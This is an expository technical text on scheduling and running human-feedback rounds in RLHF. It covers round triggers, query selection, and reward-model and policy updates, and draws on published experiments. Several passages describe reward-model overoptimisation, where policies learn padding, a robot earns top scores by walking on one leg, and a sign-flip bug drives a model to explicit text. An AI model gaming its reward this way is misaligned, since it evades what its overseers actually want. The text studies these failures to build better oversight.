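Suppose the summariser is trained without a KL penalty, so that its KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, and it reaches 4 nats after 1,000 steps. If the team doubled the policy's speed but still held rounds every 1,000 steps, the divergence would reach 16 nats before the next round. If the team instead held a round whenever the divergence reached 4 nats, the next round would come after 500 steps.

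The same rule lets the team book raters in advance. When the divergence reaches 1 nat, a quarter of the limit, the policy has taken about half the steps it needs to reach the limit. If that took two days, the team can expect to need its raters in another two. This forecast becomes unreliable if a KL penalty slows the policy's divergence.

A strong penalty can keep the policy from reaching the KL divergence that triggers the next round. Ziegler and colleagues used a controller that compared the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy with a target, then raised or lowered the penalty by up to 2% at each update. If the target were 6 nats and the first trigger were set at 8, the second round might never happen. The reward model could still become outdated, because a policy's behaviour can keep changing while its KL divergence from the starting policy stays the same.

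A team could instead build the rounds into the controller by raising the target only after raters have answered new questions. For equal moves of d = 2, the targets would be 4, 16, 36 and 64 nats from the starting policy. If the raters were late, the policy could keep training near the current target without moving much further away. Ziegler and colleagues did not test this design.

The limit is hard to choose because the divergence at which quality peaks varies between reward models. A team could start with a low limit and raise it only if raters still prefer the newest policy at the end of each interval.

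### Rounds triggered by uncertainty

Another kind of trigger starts a round when the system can no longer predict which output people would prefer. *RIGA* (Benabbou, Leroy and Lust, 2023) applies this idea to evolutionary search using regret, which is the most a recommended solution could fall short of the best alternative under any preferences that fit the person's answers so far.

Suppose a traveller wants to minimise w × time + (1 − w) × money, where w is unknown and time and money are each scored from 0 to 10. Suppose also that a program queries the traveller whenever its best recommendation has a possible regret above 1.

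1. Route A costs 2 in time and 8 in money, while route B costs 6 and 5. If the traveller cares only about money, A is worse by 3. If only time matters, B is worse by 4. Both risks are above 1, so the program asks.
2. The traveller prefers A. This means that w is above 3/7, and A's possible regret falls to zero.
3. The search finds route C, which costs 4 and 6. With w above 3/7, C could be better than A by at most 0.3, so the program does not ask.
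4. The search finds route D, which costs 5 and 2. D could be better than A by up to 2.1, and no other route is a safe choice either, so the program asks again.

RIGA asks a question only when new solutions make the choice uncertain. On route-planning problems with 300 cities and seven goals, it needed at most 25 questions. IPMA, an older method that asks periodically and gradually lowers the chance of a question during the search, needed 30 to 60 on smaller problems. The two methods also generate solutions differently, so the lower count can't be attributed to the timing of the questions alone.

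This calculation is practical because the preferences depend on only a few unknown weights. A neural reward model has too many parameters for a team to check every version that fits the answers, so teams usually train an ensemble, a set of separately trained reward models, instead. Christiano and colleagues trained three, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and used the disagreement between the models to choose clips for raters. A team could also use this disagreement to decide when to hold a round.

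To set a baseline, the team would have the current policy write several hundred pairs of summaries just after a round, and measure how much the reward models' predictions differ on each pair. It would repeat the measurement with new pairs during training and start another round when the average difference had, for example, doubled.

| Situation | Three predictions that A beats B | Standard deviation |
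|---|---|---|
| Just after a round | 70%, 75%, 80% | 4 points |
| Unfamiliar outputs | 40%, 70%, 95% | 22 points |
| All models overrate padding | 97%, 98%, 98% | less than 1 point |

The last row shows how this trigger can fail. All three models learned from the same round of comparisons, so they can share the padding mistake and agree on it confidently. Disagreement is much less likely to reveal a mistake that all the models have learned than something they have not learned. It was also only a rough guide for Christiano and colleagues, who found that using it to choose questions made performance worse on some tasks.

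Distance and disagreement catch different failures, so a team could use both and run a round when either passes its limit. The padding mistake would probably trigger the distance rule as the policy's summaries grew longer. A small policy change that produced unfamiliar outputs might trigger the disagreement rule first. These are reasons to expect the combination to work, but neither Gao and colleagues nor Christiano and colleagues tested either measurement as a way to time rounds.

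### Letting people call a round

The decision maker can also control how often the search asks for input, as in NAUTILUS, a method that Li, Lai and Yao (2022) mention in *Interactive Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization via Learning-to-Rank*. Their own search asks after a set number of generations, but the decision maker can end it at any time.

An accident at OpenAI shows why raters should have a way to interrupt training. Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. The policy kept writing fluent text but learned to produce what raters liked least. Because raters had instructions to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, the policy soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested giving every rater a way to halt the process, like the cord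 that Toyota workers can pull to stop a production line.

### A timetable with an early-warning rule

The main practical problem with triggers is that raters need notice. The hypothetical team's ten raters can answer 5,000 comparisons in about a day and a half, but if they need three days' notice, a sudden trigger leaves training idle for three days before the round starts. A fixed timetable avoids this wait but can leave a bad reward model in use until the next scheduled round.

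The team can combine the two. It could book four rounds in advance, with shorter intervals at the start if it plans to lower the learning rate, and measure distance and disagreement throughout. If either measurement passes its limit before the next booked round, the team pauses policy training and asks whether the raters can come sooner. Otherwise, the round goes ahead on the booked date, because both measurements can miss an error that raters would notice immediately.

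## Choosing which questions to ask and which to skip

When raters answer in a few large rounds, a team has to choose thousands of questions before seeing any of the answers. A learner that asks one question at a time can drop a subject as soon as the answers settle it, but in a round of 5,000, near-duplicate questions can use up much of the budget before any answers arrive.

Suppose the invented team's reward model can't predict whether raters like bullet points. A ranking by uncertainty might then put 2,000 pairs of summaries that differ in this way into one round. If opinion is about evenly divided, 100 answers would be enough to estimate how often raters prefer bullet points, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The other 1,900 answers would reduce that error to about 1 point and take nearly 32 hours of rating.

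### Disagreement and expected information

One common way to find useful questions is to pick the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most, as Christiano and colleagues did. Another is to estimate how much information an answer would provide. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, give the standard formula:

expected information = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

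H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a question with two possible answers, it is 1 bit when both are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the part that comes from the rater's unpredictability, which would remain even if the team knew which model was right.

| Two models' predictions that A wins | Standard deviation | Expected information |
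|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 points | 0 bits |
| 40% and 60% | 10 points | 0.03 bits |
| 1% and 21% | 10 points | 0.09 bits |
| 10% and 90% | 40 points | 0.53 bits |

A rater's answer gives three times as much information about which of two models is right when the models put the chance of the rater choosing A at 1% and 21% as when they put it at 40% and 60%, although both pairs are 20 percentage points apart. With predictions of 1% and 21%, an answer of A is 21 times as likely under one model as under the other. With predictions of 40% and 60%, either answer is only 1.5 times as likely under one model as under the other.

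Park and Collins wanted to personalise assistive robots, where each question requires the user to try a new control setting and compare it with the previous one. The system can't be sure how a setting will affect a particular person, so the comparison it expects to be most informative may not be the one the user experiences. Their rule therefore scores a setting by how much trying it should reduce uncertainty about other settings, especially those where it is unclear whether the user would prefer them to the current one. In tests on simulated users, the rule learned preferences significantly more efficiently than rules that maximise the information from the next answer.

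A rule of this kind should also assign little value to near-duplicate questions, because answering one reduces the uncertainty about the others. But Park and Collins chose each question after receiving the previous answer, so they did not test this on batches.

### Variety within a batch

A simple way to avoid duplicates is to sort the candidate questions into groups of similar ones and ask one from each group. A more precise method uses an uncertainty measure from Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*. It describes each output by a list of numerical features. If x is the difference between the features of two outputs, the uncertainty about their comparison is

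u = √(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x)

where Σ is a matrix that starts as a multiple of the identity and gains xxᵀ with every question asked.

Suppose two summaries differ by 1 in a single feature, such as the use of bullet points, and Σ starts as the identity. After n questions about that feature, the formula gives an uncertainty of u = 1/√(1 + n), which is 1 before any questions, 0.5 after three and 0.1 after 99. Pairs that differ only in their opening sentence keep an uncertainty of 1 until the team asks about openings.

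The raters' answers don't appear in this formula. A team can therefore pick the most uncertain pair, update Σ as if raters had already judged it, and repeat until the batch is full. After a few questions about bullet points, the method moves on to openings. Ji and colleagues used the measure to decide whether to ask a single question, so using it to fill a batch extends their work.

Choosing questions for variety and information has not always helped as much as expected. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) point out that elaborate selection methods for robots often did only slightly better than choosing questions at random, and they set out to explain why.

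### Questions about behaviour the policy has abandoned

PEBBLE and similar robot-training methods store past behaviour in a replay buffer, which they use both for training and for choosing clips to show raters. The most informative clips may show behaviour that the policy no longer produces, so the raters' answers can improve the reward model overall without helping the policy. Hu and colleagues call this query-policy misalignment.

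The hypothetical team would have the same problem if it chose questions from every summary saved since training began. The summariser might have stopped using bullet points long ago, but pairs containing bulleted summaries could still rank high as questions to ask because the reward model's predictions for them are still uncertain.

Hu and colleagues first demonstrated the problem on a small navigation task. An agent had to cross a flat space to a goal, and a simulated rater answered eight comparisons, one per session. They ran PEBBLE three times, choosing clips at random, by disagreement between reward models, or from recent behaviour only. Random and disagreement-based selection usually chose clips from places the current policy rarely visited. The agent learned much better when the questions concerned its recent behaviour.

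In three simulated walking and running tasks, researchers calculated how likely the current policy was to produce the movements in each clip. The clips PEBBLE chose were unlikely under the policy. When the researchers restricted the choice to recent clips and changed nothing else, the chosen clips were much more likely under the policy and the robots performed considerably better.

A short calculation supports the idea. Let ε be the reward model's average error on the behaviour the policy currently shows. Let γ be the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count, and let α be the error in the system's estimate of total future reward under the learned reward model. The average error in estimating the true future reward is then at most

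ε/(1 − γ) + α

These experiments use γ = 0.99, so a reward error of 0.01 per step can add up to an error of 1 in the total. The formula does not include errors about behaviour that the policy never shows.

This bound applies only to the current policy. Further training may lead to new behaviour that the reward model scores incorrectly, and the bound doesn't cover that. Having asked questions recently therefore doesn't make it safe to wait a long time before asking more. Hu and colleagues also saw progress stall on some tasks after the questions stopped.

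### The gains from recent questions

The full method, called query-policy alignment, has three parts:

- It chooses questions at random from the most recent runs, usually the last ten.
- It takes half of the policy's training data from those recent runs and half from the whole replay buffer.
- It cuts 20 pairs of shorter clips from each pair that the rater has judged, and gives them all the same answer.

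It needs only one reward model, because it doesn't measure disagreement. Hu and colleagues compared it with PEBBLE, using a simulated rater and the same number of comparisons. The last column gives the result of training directly on the true reward.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | Query-policy alignment | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 60 | 205 | 672 | 949 |
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
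| Walker, walking | 150 | 571 | 862 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped, running | 1,000 | 410 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |
| Robot arm, opening a door | 3,000 | 80% | 84% | 100% |

On the walking task, the method did better with 60 comparisons than PEBBLE did with 150. The gain was much smaller for opening a door, and results varied widely between the five runs of each method. The method still did better on the walking task when the researchers changed how often they asked questions. It also did better than PEBBLE in a small test with 100 answers from real people.

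These figures measure all three parts together. When Hu and colleagues added the parts one at a time, recent questions helped, but the method also needed the recent training data to succeed. Drawing 20% or 50% of the questions from the whole buffer worsened performance. Choosing from too few runs could also reduce the benefit, probably because the clips became near-duplicates.

In a later, less favourable comparison, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025, *SENIOR*) tested the method on six robot-arm tasks. Its average final success rate was 53%, the same as PEBBLE's. It did much better than PEBBLE at pressing a handle (80% against 42%) but much worse at closing a window (26% against 60%). Recent questions are a sensible default, but they don't guarantee better results.

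For a language model, periodic collection already includes this remedy, as long as the current policy writes the outputs for each round. The resulting reward model may be reliable only on outputs similar to that policy's, which is a disadvantage if the team wants to reuse the reward model to train another policy, as McKinney and colleagues tried to do.

### Pairs that look identical to people

A simulated rater can compare two clips whose true rewards differ only slightly, but people often can't. Hejna and Sadigh (2022) ran into this problem in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* when they replaced simulated answers with human ones.

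In one study, researchers trained a reward model on ten earlier robot-arm tasks so that it could adapt to a new task after relatively few questions. With a simulated rater, it generally matched earlier results using a twentieth of the comparisons. The system picked pairs to compare based on how much three reward models disagreed about them. When people answered instead, many of the chosen pairs looked identical because the robot's joint positions differed only slightly.

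Hejna and Sadigh made three changes:

- They let people skip pairs they could not judge.
- They chose more questions at random, including the first half of all questions in the human robot-arm experiments.
- They let the policy train for longer between sessions.

The third change was to train for longer between sessions, partly in response to mistakes and inconsistent answers. The researchers hoped this would give them more data on what the current policy did. They doubled the interval from 5,000 to 10,000 steps for closing a window and closing a door. The window task used up to 25 sessions with the simulated rater but only eight with a person, who answered or skipped 64 questions in total.

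Their method learned both tasks, and people found its questions easier to answer than PEBBLE's. The earlier training had taught the reward model to favour handling objects, so the robot's clips showed clearer differences, such as an open window against a closed one. Raters have more to compare once a policy has made visible progress, which may be another reason to wait between rounds. But Hejna and Sadigh changed several things at once, so we can't tell from their results how much the longer intervals helped.

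The main human experiments relied on one person who knew the tasks well. In a separate test, four people each trained a simulated arm to reach a target. Performance began to fall only when fewer than about 75% of a person's answers agreed with the true reward.

A skipped question still takes the rater's time. Hejna and Sadigh counted skips towards the question total, while Hu and colleagues did not. A team that compares selection methods should count skips, or a method that produces many unanswerable questions will look more efficient than it is. If 30% of the pairs in the invented team's 5,000-question round were impossible to judge, raters would spend 25 hours on them.

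### Choosing pairs that people can tell apart

Skipping deals with a bad question after the rater has seen it. Ni and colleagues try to avoid such questions by selecting clips with plenty of movement in different directions. Their method works in three steps:

1. It draws pairs of clips at random from the replay buffer.
2. It measures how tightly the positions of the robot's gripper cluster within each clip. If the gripper hardly moves, its positions are close together. The method keeps the 30% of pairs with the most movement.
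3. It finds the main line of movement in each clip and calculates the cosine of the angle between the two lines. The cosine is 1 for movement in the same direction, 0 at right angles and −1 in opposite directions. The method asks about the pairs with the lowest values.

The third step needs care because Ni and colleagues find the line with principal component analysis, which gives an axis but not the direction the robot moved along it. Unless the software sets the direction consistently, two identical movements could receive a score of −1 and look like opposites.

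Ni and colleagues combined this selection with a bonus for exploring states that resemble the preferred clips but that the robot has rarely visited. Adding both parts to PEBBLE raised average success on the six robot-arm tasks from 53% to 86%, and adding them to a stronger method called MRN raised it from 54% to 97%. On the task of locking a door, the improved MRN reached nearly 100% with 250 comparisons, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more. Each part also helped on its own.

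All the answers came from a simulated rater, which can't confuse similar clips, so the experiment did not measure whether people found the questions easier. Clips with more movement may have helped simply because they contain more information about the task. When the researchers made 10% of the answers wrong, success fell sharply on the two tasks they tested, which is indirect evidence that clear questions would help people.

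A useful question is one that the rater can answer but the reward model can't predict. Selecting only pairs with obvious differences would waste many questions, since the model can often predict those answers already. For summaries, a team could first remove pairs that state the same facts in nearly the same words, then rank the rest by disagreement or expected information.

### Skipping predictable questions

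A system can also skip a question when it can already predict the answer well enough. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) developed such a rule in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*, with guarantees on both the number of questions and the regret.

Suppose the invented team has several styles of summary and wants to use the best one for each article. For every new article, the algorithm does the following:

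1. It keeps every preference function, meaning every rule for predicting the raters' choices, that is consistent enough with the answers so far.
2. It finds the best style for the article according to each of these functions.
3. If they all give the same style, it uses that style and asks nothing.
4. Otherwise, it asks a rater to compare two of the styles that could still be best, and updates its estimate.

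At first, the algorithm picks the two styles at random from those still in contention. Once its estimated regret passes a limit, it gives more weight to styles predicted to do well.

Let T be the number of articles and A the number of styles. Let Δ be the smallest lead in preference that the best style has over any other on any article. Let d be the eluder dimension of the set of preference functions. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the guarantees are:

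- regret of at most the smaller of √(AT) and A²d/Δ
- at most the smaller of T and A³d²/Δ² questions

With a million articles, two styles, d = 4 and Δ = 0.1, the limit on questions is 8 × 16/0.01 = 12,800, or about 1.3% of the articles, and the limit on regret is 160. With ten styles, the limit on questions rises to 1.6 million, which is more than one per article, so it no longer guarantees that any questions will be skipped. Near-ties also raise the limit. With two styles and Δ = 0.05, it would be 51,200.

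Some of this querying is unavoidable. Sekhari and colleagues proved that any method whose regret never exceeds the order of √(AT) must sometimes ask about a fixed share of all the articles. This happens when Δ is about √(A/T), or only 0.0014 for two styles and a million articles.

Ji and colleagues removed the dependence on A by assuming that each output's score is a weighted sum of d known features. Their algorithm asks only if the uncertainty u is above a threshold Γ. Because every question lowers the uncertainty about similar pairs, the number of questions is at most of the order of d/Γ². Setting Γ near Δ/√d gives

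- regret of order d²/Δ
- d²/Δ² questions

With d = 4 and Δ = 0.1, this comes to 1,600 questions, however many styles there are. The team must know Δ to set the threshold, but Sekhari and colleagues' algorithm doesn't require it. Both algorithms can use each answer before deciding on the next question. In a large round, the team has to use the same model for thousands of decisions about what to skip before any new answers can change it.

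### Training a language model with half the labels

Ji and colleagues adapted the rule to a 7-billion-parameter language model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO). The labels, or raters' answers, came from an existing dataset of about 62,000 comparisons. The system used a label only if the predicted scores of the two replies differed by less than 1.5, which gave the higher-scoring reply less than an 82% chance of being preferred. Otherwise, it trained on its own prediction as if it were a rater's answer. The paper's formula reverses the inequality, but its explanation and results fit the rule described here.

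The researchers then tested the models on six public benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Training | Labels used | Average score | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0 | 57.29 | 40.36 | 27.90 |
| Ordinary DPO | 62,000 | 58.66 | 41.88 | 29.72 |
| Ordinary DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 | 41.41 | 30.17 |
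| Skipping, threshold 1.5 | 32,000 | 59.01 | 45.52 | 28.51 |
| Skipping, threshold 1.0 | 16,000 | 58.12 | 48.41 | 20.39 |
| Skipping, threshold 0.8, without its own predictions | 38,000 | 58.46 | 41.39 | 29.26 |

With a threshold of 1.5, the system saved 48% of the labels and scored slightly higher on average than ordinary DPO. But stopping ordinary DPO after 35,700 labels lowered its score by only 0.06 points, so most of the saving was possible without choosing which questions to ask. The higher average came entirely from TruthfulQA, and on the other five benchmarks the skipping model scored an average of 0.31 points lower than ordinary DPO.

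The system's own predictions seem to have mattered more than its choice of questions. Without those predictions, it used 38,000 labels and did slightly worse than ordinary DPO did with 35,700. A lower threshold was also risky, because with only 16,000 labels the mathematics score fell well below its level before preference training. The training was meant to produce replies that people prefer, which none of these benchmarks measures.

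The score difference is also a weaker guide than u, the uncertainty measure in the theory. If raters are evenly divided between two kinds of reply, the predicted scores stay close however many answers the team collects, and the system keeps asking. A system that used u would eventually stop asking, because u would fall with each question. Ji and colleagues note that their guarantees don't cover the language-model version.

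### When the model is confidently wrong

Skipping works badly when the reward model is confident and wrong. In the earlier padding example, the model scores the 160-word summary 4 points above the 80-word one, but raters would prefer the shorter summary 88% of the time. Since the gap is well above the threshold of 1.5, the system would skip the question that could correct the mistake. If it also trained on its own predictions, it would reinforce the preference for padding.

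Selecting questions by disagreement or expected information also misses any mistake that every reward model in the ensemble shares. The guarantees of Sekhari and colleagues don't cover this case either, because they assume that the system can represent the true preference function. If it can't, the remaining functions may all agree on the wrong answer, and the system will stop querying the rater.

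Having raters compare a small random sample of the skipped pairs offers some protection. Suppose the current policy writes 10,000 pairs of summaries for a round and the rule skips half of them. Raters could compare 250 of the skipped pairs in about four hours. If a tenth of the skipped pairs contained the padding mistake, the sample would include about 25 such pairs, and raters would contradict the model on about 22 of them.

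The team should compare the number of these contradictions with the number the model's probabilities imply. If the model predicted the preferred option with 98% probability in each of 100 sampled pairs, it should be wrong on about two. More than 20 errors would be strong evidence that the model is overconfident.

Rare mistakes are harder to catch. A sample of 250 has a 92% chance of including at least one example of a mistake that affects 1% of the skipped pairs, but only a 22% chance if the mistake affects 1 in 1,000. One example may not be enough to reveal a pattern, so a team worried about a rare but serious mistake needs a larger sample or a search aimed at that mistake.

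The random sample should come from the current policy's outputs, because Hu and colleagues found that questions about older behaviour made training less efficient. It should also include pairs that a filter for movement or distinctness would remove. Ji and colleagues did not use such a sample, so its benefit in their setting is untested.

Checking a sample corrects only the pairs in it. In this example, the sample contains about 25 of the 500 padded pairs, and a system that trains on its own predictions would still use the wrong answer for the other 475. The team should therefore wait for the sample's results before training on any predictions, and discard the predictions in the range of confidence where raters often disagree.

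## Updating the preference model and the policy

When a round ends, the hypothetical team has 5,000 new comparisons, a reward model that may be out of date, and a partly trained policy. It must decide whether to pool the new comparisons with the old ones, whether to refit the reward model from scratch, and whether to continue training the current policy or restart from the initial one. Until the next round, it can also limit how far the policy moves or adjust the reward model without querying raters.

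### Four rounds on AlpacaFarm

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tests all of these decisions except how to refit the reward model. It uses AlpacaFarm, a collection of 52,000 instructions for simulating human-feedback experiments, and a Pythia language model with 410 million parameters as the policy. The researchers repeated the following steps four times:

1. The latest policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
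2. A reward model with 7 billion parameters acts as the simulated rater and picks the better answer.
3. The researchers fit a much smaller reward model, with 70 million or 160 million parameters, to the comparisons.
4. The policy trains for 6,000 steps against the small model, with a very weak KL penalty.

They tested several options for each decision, usually with eight random seeds.

| Decision | Options |
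|---|---|
| Comparisons to fit | Newest round only; all rounds pooled; a sample from all rounds, no larger than one round |
| Score to maximise | Newest reward model's; average of all the models' scores; lowest of their scores; score from one model with averaged parameters |
| Where the policy starts | Starting policy; latest policy; a point between the two |

Overoptimisation was severe after a single round. The simulated rater's average score fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the starting policy. After four rounds, with the policy restarted each time, the score stayed positive at those distances whichever comparisons the researchers used. The gap between the small model's scores and the simulated rater's narrowed with each round, but most methods gained little after the third. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round with every combination of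 choices.

A distance of 200 nats is less extreme than it sounds, because answers could run to 256 tokens. At that length, it is about 0.8 nats per token, compared with about 0.4 for the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed over 24 tokens.

Average scores can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers, which influence the policy most. The researchers therefore also compared the two models' full score distributions, after rescaling each to the same mean and variance. In every round, the distributions diverged again once the policy had moved far enough, and this happened fastest in the first round. A restarted policy moves towards the outputs in the newest comparisons and then past them, so each new reward model is reliable for only part of the next interval.

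Repeated rounds of updating the reward model and the policy are not guaranteed to converge. They have converged when training a policy against the reward model, collecting new comparisons, and refitting produces the same reward model again. The known proof that repeated refitting reaches such a point assumes that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's outputs, which reinforcement learning doesn't ensure.

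### Pooling old and new comparisons

Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best in the AlpacaFarm experiments. It was already ahead in the second round, and its lead was clearest between 50 and 200 nats.

Part of this lead came from having more data. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had been trained on 4,000 comparisons, and the one fitted to only the newest round on 1,000. Gao and colleagues' reward models did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, so pooling may matter less for a team that collects 5,000 in each round.

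The sampled version, which also used 1,000 comparisons but drew them from all the rounds, separates the two effects. It did slightly better than using the newest 1,000, so old comparisons were worth keeping even when they displaced new ones. This is probably partly because a restarted policy begins by writing answers like those in the first round, which its reward model must score correctly.

Combining the reward models worked less well. With the 70-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or the parameters gave no significant gain over using the newest model alone. With the 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest came close to pooling by the fourth round. But both methods have to run every earlier reward model on every answer, and the early models were not trained on anything like the latest policy's outputs.

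The hypothetical team should pool its old and new comparisons. Saving computing time is a weak reason to discard the old ones, because in most projects fitting the reward model takes much less time than training the policy. Evidence that the raters' standards had changed would be a better reason.

### Refitting from scratch or continuing

The AlpacaFarm experiments always fitted the new reward model from the same base model, so they don't show whether continuing to train the previous one would have worked as well. Asghari and colleagues reset the reward model in their periodic runs and continued training it in their online runs, but these runs also differed in other ways.

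Continuing to train the existing preference model takes less computation than refitting it from scratch. Over four rounds of 5,000 comparisons, refitting on the pooled data processes 50,000 comparisons, while continuing on only the newest ones processes 20,000. However, a model trained only on new comparisons can lose what it learned from earlier rounds. A compromise is to mix each later round's 5,000 new comparisons with 5,000 randomly chosen old ones, which brings the total to 35,000. For a team that holds only four rounds, the difference in computation is small, and refitting from scratch is safer. A team that updates after every batch of 64 has little choice but to continue training the existing model.

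Either way, the new model's scores cannot be compared directly with the old one's, because only the differences between scores affect the predictions. Before comparing scores across rounds, the team should shift them so that a fixed set of summaries has the same average under both models.

The spread of the scores can also change. A more confident reward model may put the same two summaries 4 points apart instead of 2. If the KL penalty's strength, β, stays at 1, a fully trained policy would favour the better summary by an extra factor of exp(4), or about 55, instead of exp(2), or about 7.4. Doubling every score difference has the same effect on the policy as halving β.

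### Restarting the policy

Restarting from the initial policy after each round gave the most reliable results on AlpacaFarm. When training instead continued from the latest policy, using sampled comparisons, the policy overoptimised in the first two rounds and never recovered; the simulated rater's average score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. With the same sampling method but a restarted policy, results improved every time.

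The researchers think the failure occurred because long training had made the policy's answers more alike, which left reinforcement learning with few alternatives to reward. This similarity would also have made the simulated rater's next comparisons less informative.

They tried a compromise that starts each interval at a point between the policy that began the previous interval and the one that ended it:

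new start = (1 − η) × previous start + η × previous end

The formula averages the policies' parameters. With η = 1 training continues from the latest policy, and with η = 0 it restarts every round. With values in between, results improved steadily from round to round, especially with the larger reward model, but after four rounds they were still worse than with a full restart. The runs that had overoptimised most did not recover with these values either.

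Restarting the policy discards the training already done. If the team trains for 1,000 steps in each of four intervals and continues each time, it runs 4,000 steps in total. If it restarts each time but trains as far as the continuing policy would have gone, it needs 1,000 + 2,000 + 3,000 + 4,000 = 10,000 steps. Restarting for only 1,000 steps each time takes no more computation than continuing, but the policy never gets more than 1,000 steps of training from its starting point. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* acknowledges that this limits what the policy can gain. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic accepted the same limit and restarted their policy at every iteration.

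A policy that has not overoptimised needs less correction. Ackermann and colleagues continued from the latest policy through five stages of training, with a much stronger KL penalty, and the policy's measured quality rose at every stage. The hypothetical team could save the policy several times during each interval. If raters in the next round still prefer the newest version, training can continue from there. If they don't, the team should go back to the last version the raters preferred, or to the starting policy if no saved version is clearly better.

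### Stored experience with out-of-date scores

Changing the reward model causes more trouble for algorithms that reuse old experience. Christiano and colleagues used algorithms that learn from fresh behaviour and then discard it. These are less sensitive to changes in the reward, but they need a lot of simulated practice. *PEBBLE* uses soft actor-critic, which learns repeatedly from past steps in a replay buffer. Each step is stored with the reward it received at the time.

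Suppose the invented team trained its summariser in this way. The first reward model gave the padded 160-word summary 8 points and the 80-word one 4. After the second round, the new model corrects these scores to 2 and 4, but the buffer still holds padded summaries marked 8. If half of the stored padded summaries carry the old score and half the new one, their average is 5, and the learner still favours padding. It would favour the shorter summary only if more than two-thirds of them carried the new score.

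For robots, such errors also add up over time, because the learner bases its estimate of future reward at each step on its estimate for the next step.

*PEBBLE* keeps the training scores consistent by rescoring the whole buffer whenever the reward model changes. The buffer records what the robot observed and did, so the new model can score each step without more simulation or human answers. The learner's estimates of future reward still need some training to reflect the new scores.

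The researchers tested the idea on a simulated four-legged robot learning to walk from 1,400 comparisons. Rescoring alone improved performance significantly. Adding an exploration phase sped up learning and improved the final result. In that phase, the robot spends its first 10,000 steps seeking unfamiliar situations, so that the first clips show raters a wider range of behaviour.

With 1,400 comparisons from a simulated rater, the full method matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward in three tasks: a running cheetah, a walking two-legged figure and the four-legged walker. A person would take between one and two hours to make that many comparisons, at the 3 to 5 seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues measured. The researchers also reimplemented Christiano and colleagues' method with a newer algorithm, but even with as many as 2,100 comparisons, it did not match the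 same algorithm trained on the true reward.

Some behaviours needed far fewer answers. Acting as raters themselves, the researchers taught a simulated hopper to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, the four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200, and the two-legged figure to walk on both legs with another 200. The two-legged figure had earned top scores by walking on one leg when trained on the benchmark's own reward.

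A small budget of comparisons can limit performance. When Hu and colleagues later gave *PEBBLE* 100 comparisons on the two-legged walking task, it earned 41% as much reward as a policy trained on the true reward. Robot-arm tasks also needed more comparisons, and the original paper used budgets of 2,500 to 50,000 for them.

Language-model training usually scores newly written outputs at each step, so it has no large store of old scores. But it often keeps a value network, which predicts the score an output will earn and also becomes outdated when the reward model changes. Ackermann and colleagues reset the value network whenever they changed the reward model. Its predictions were poor for roughly the first 20,000 outputs after each reset, which may be why their policies did worse when they refitted the reward model more often.

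### Limiting movement between rounds

The simplest protection between rounds is the KL penalty, whose strength is β. With a fixed β, the team can't tell in advance how far the policy will move, so Ziegler and colleagues' controller adjusts β after each update:

e = (current KL − target KL) / target KL, cut off at −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × e)

With a target of 6 nats, a divergence of 6.6 gives e = 0.1 and raises β by 1%. At 7.2 nats or more, the increase is capped at 2%. Doubling β takes at least 35 updates, so a policy that suddenly starts diverging faster can overshoot the target for a while. If a new reward model has a wider spread of scores, the controller compensates by raising β until the divergence returns to the target.

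The team must also choose the reference policy. After a new round, the policy that wrote the newest outputs is a natural choice, but moving the reference weakens the penalty. If π₁ is the starting policy and r the score, a fully trained policy is

π₂ ∝ π₁ × exp(r/β)

If the team makes π₂ the new reference and trains again with the same reward model, it gets

π₃ ∝ π₂ × exp(r/β) = π₁ × exp(2r/β)

Moving the reference to the current policy and training again with the same reward model and penalty produces the same policy as one stage with half the penalty. Moving the reference is therefore safest when new answers have corrected the reward model between stages.

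### Reweighting old comparisons

A KL penalty slows changes in the policy but does not improve the reward model. Ackermann and colleagues improve it by giving more weight to the old comparisons that most resemble the policy's current outputs.

Let π₁ be the policy that wrote the compared outputs and π the current one. Let loss(A, B) be the reward model's loss on a comparison between A and B. The method follows from three steps:

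1. The team wants a low average loss on pairs written by the current policy, which writes A and B together with probability π(A) × π(B).
2. Its comparisons contain pairs written by the starting policy, with probability π₁(A) × π₁(B).
3. It can correct for the difference by multiplying each old comparison's loss by

w(A, B) = π(A) × π(B) / (π₁(A) × π₁(B))

The average of w × loss over the old pairs equals the average of the plain loss over new pairs. The chance of drawing a particular article and the chance that raters prefer A to B are the same for both policies, so they cancel out of w. The remaining terms are easy to calculate because a language model can give the probability of any text. If the current policy is 30 times as likely as the starting one to write A and half as likely to write B, the comparison gets a weight of 15.

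### Why unlimited data may not be enough

Without this correction, a reward model that can't represent the raters' preferences exactly can fail even with unlimited comparisons. Suppose the invented team's model scores summaries only by length, giving θ points for every 20 words. In the earlier padding example, raters value the 60-, 80- and 160-word summaries at 3, 4 and 2 points.

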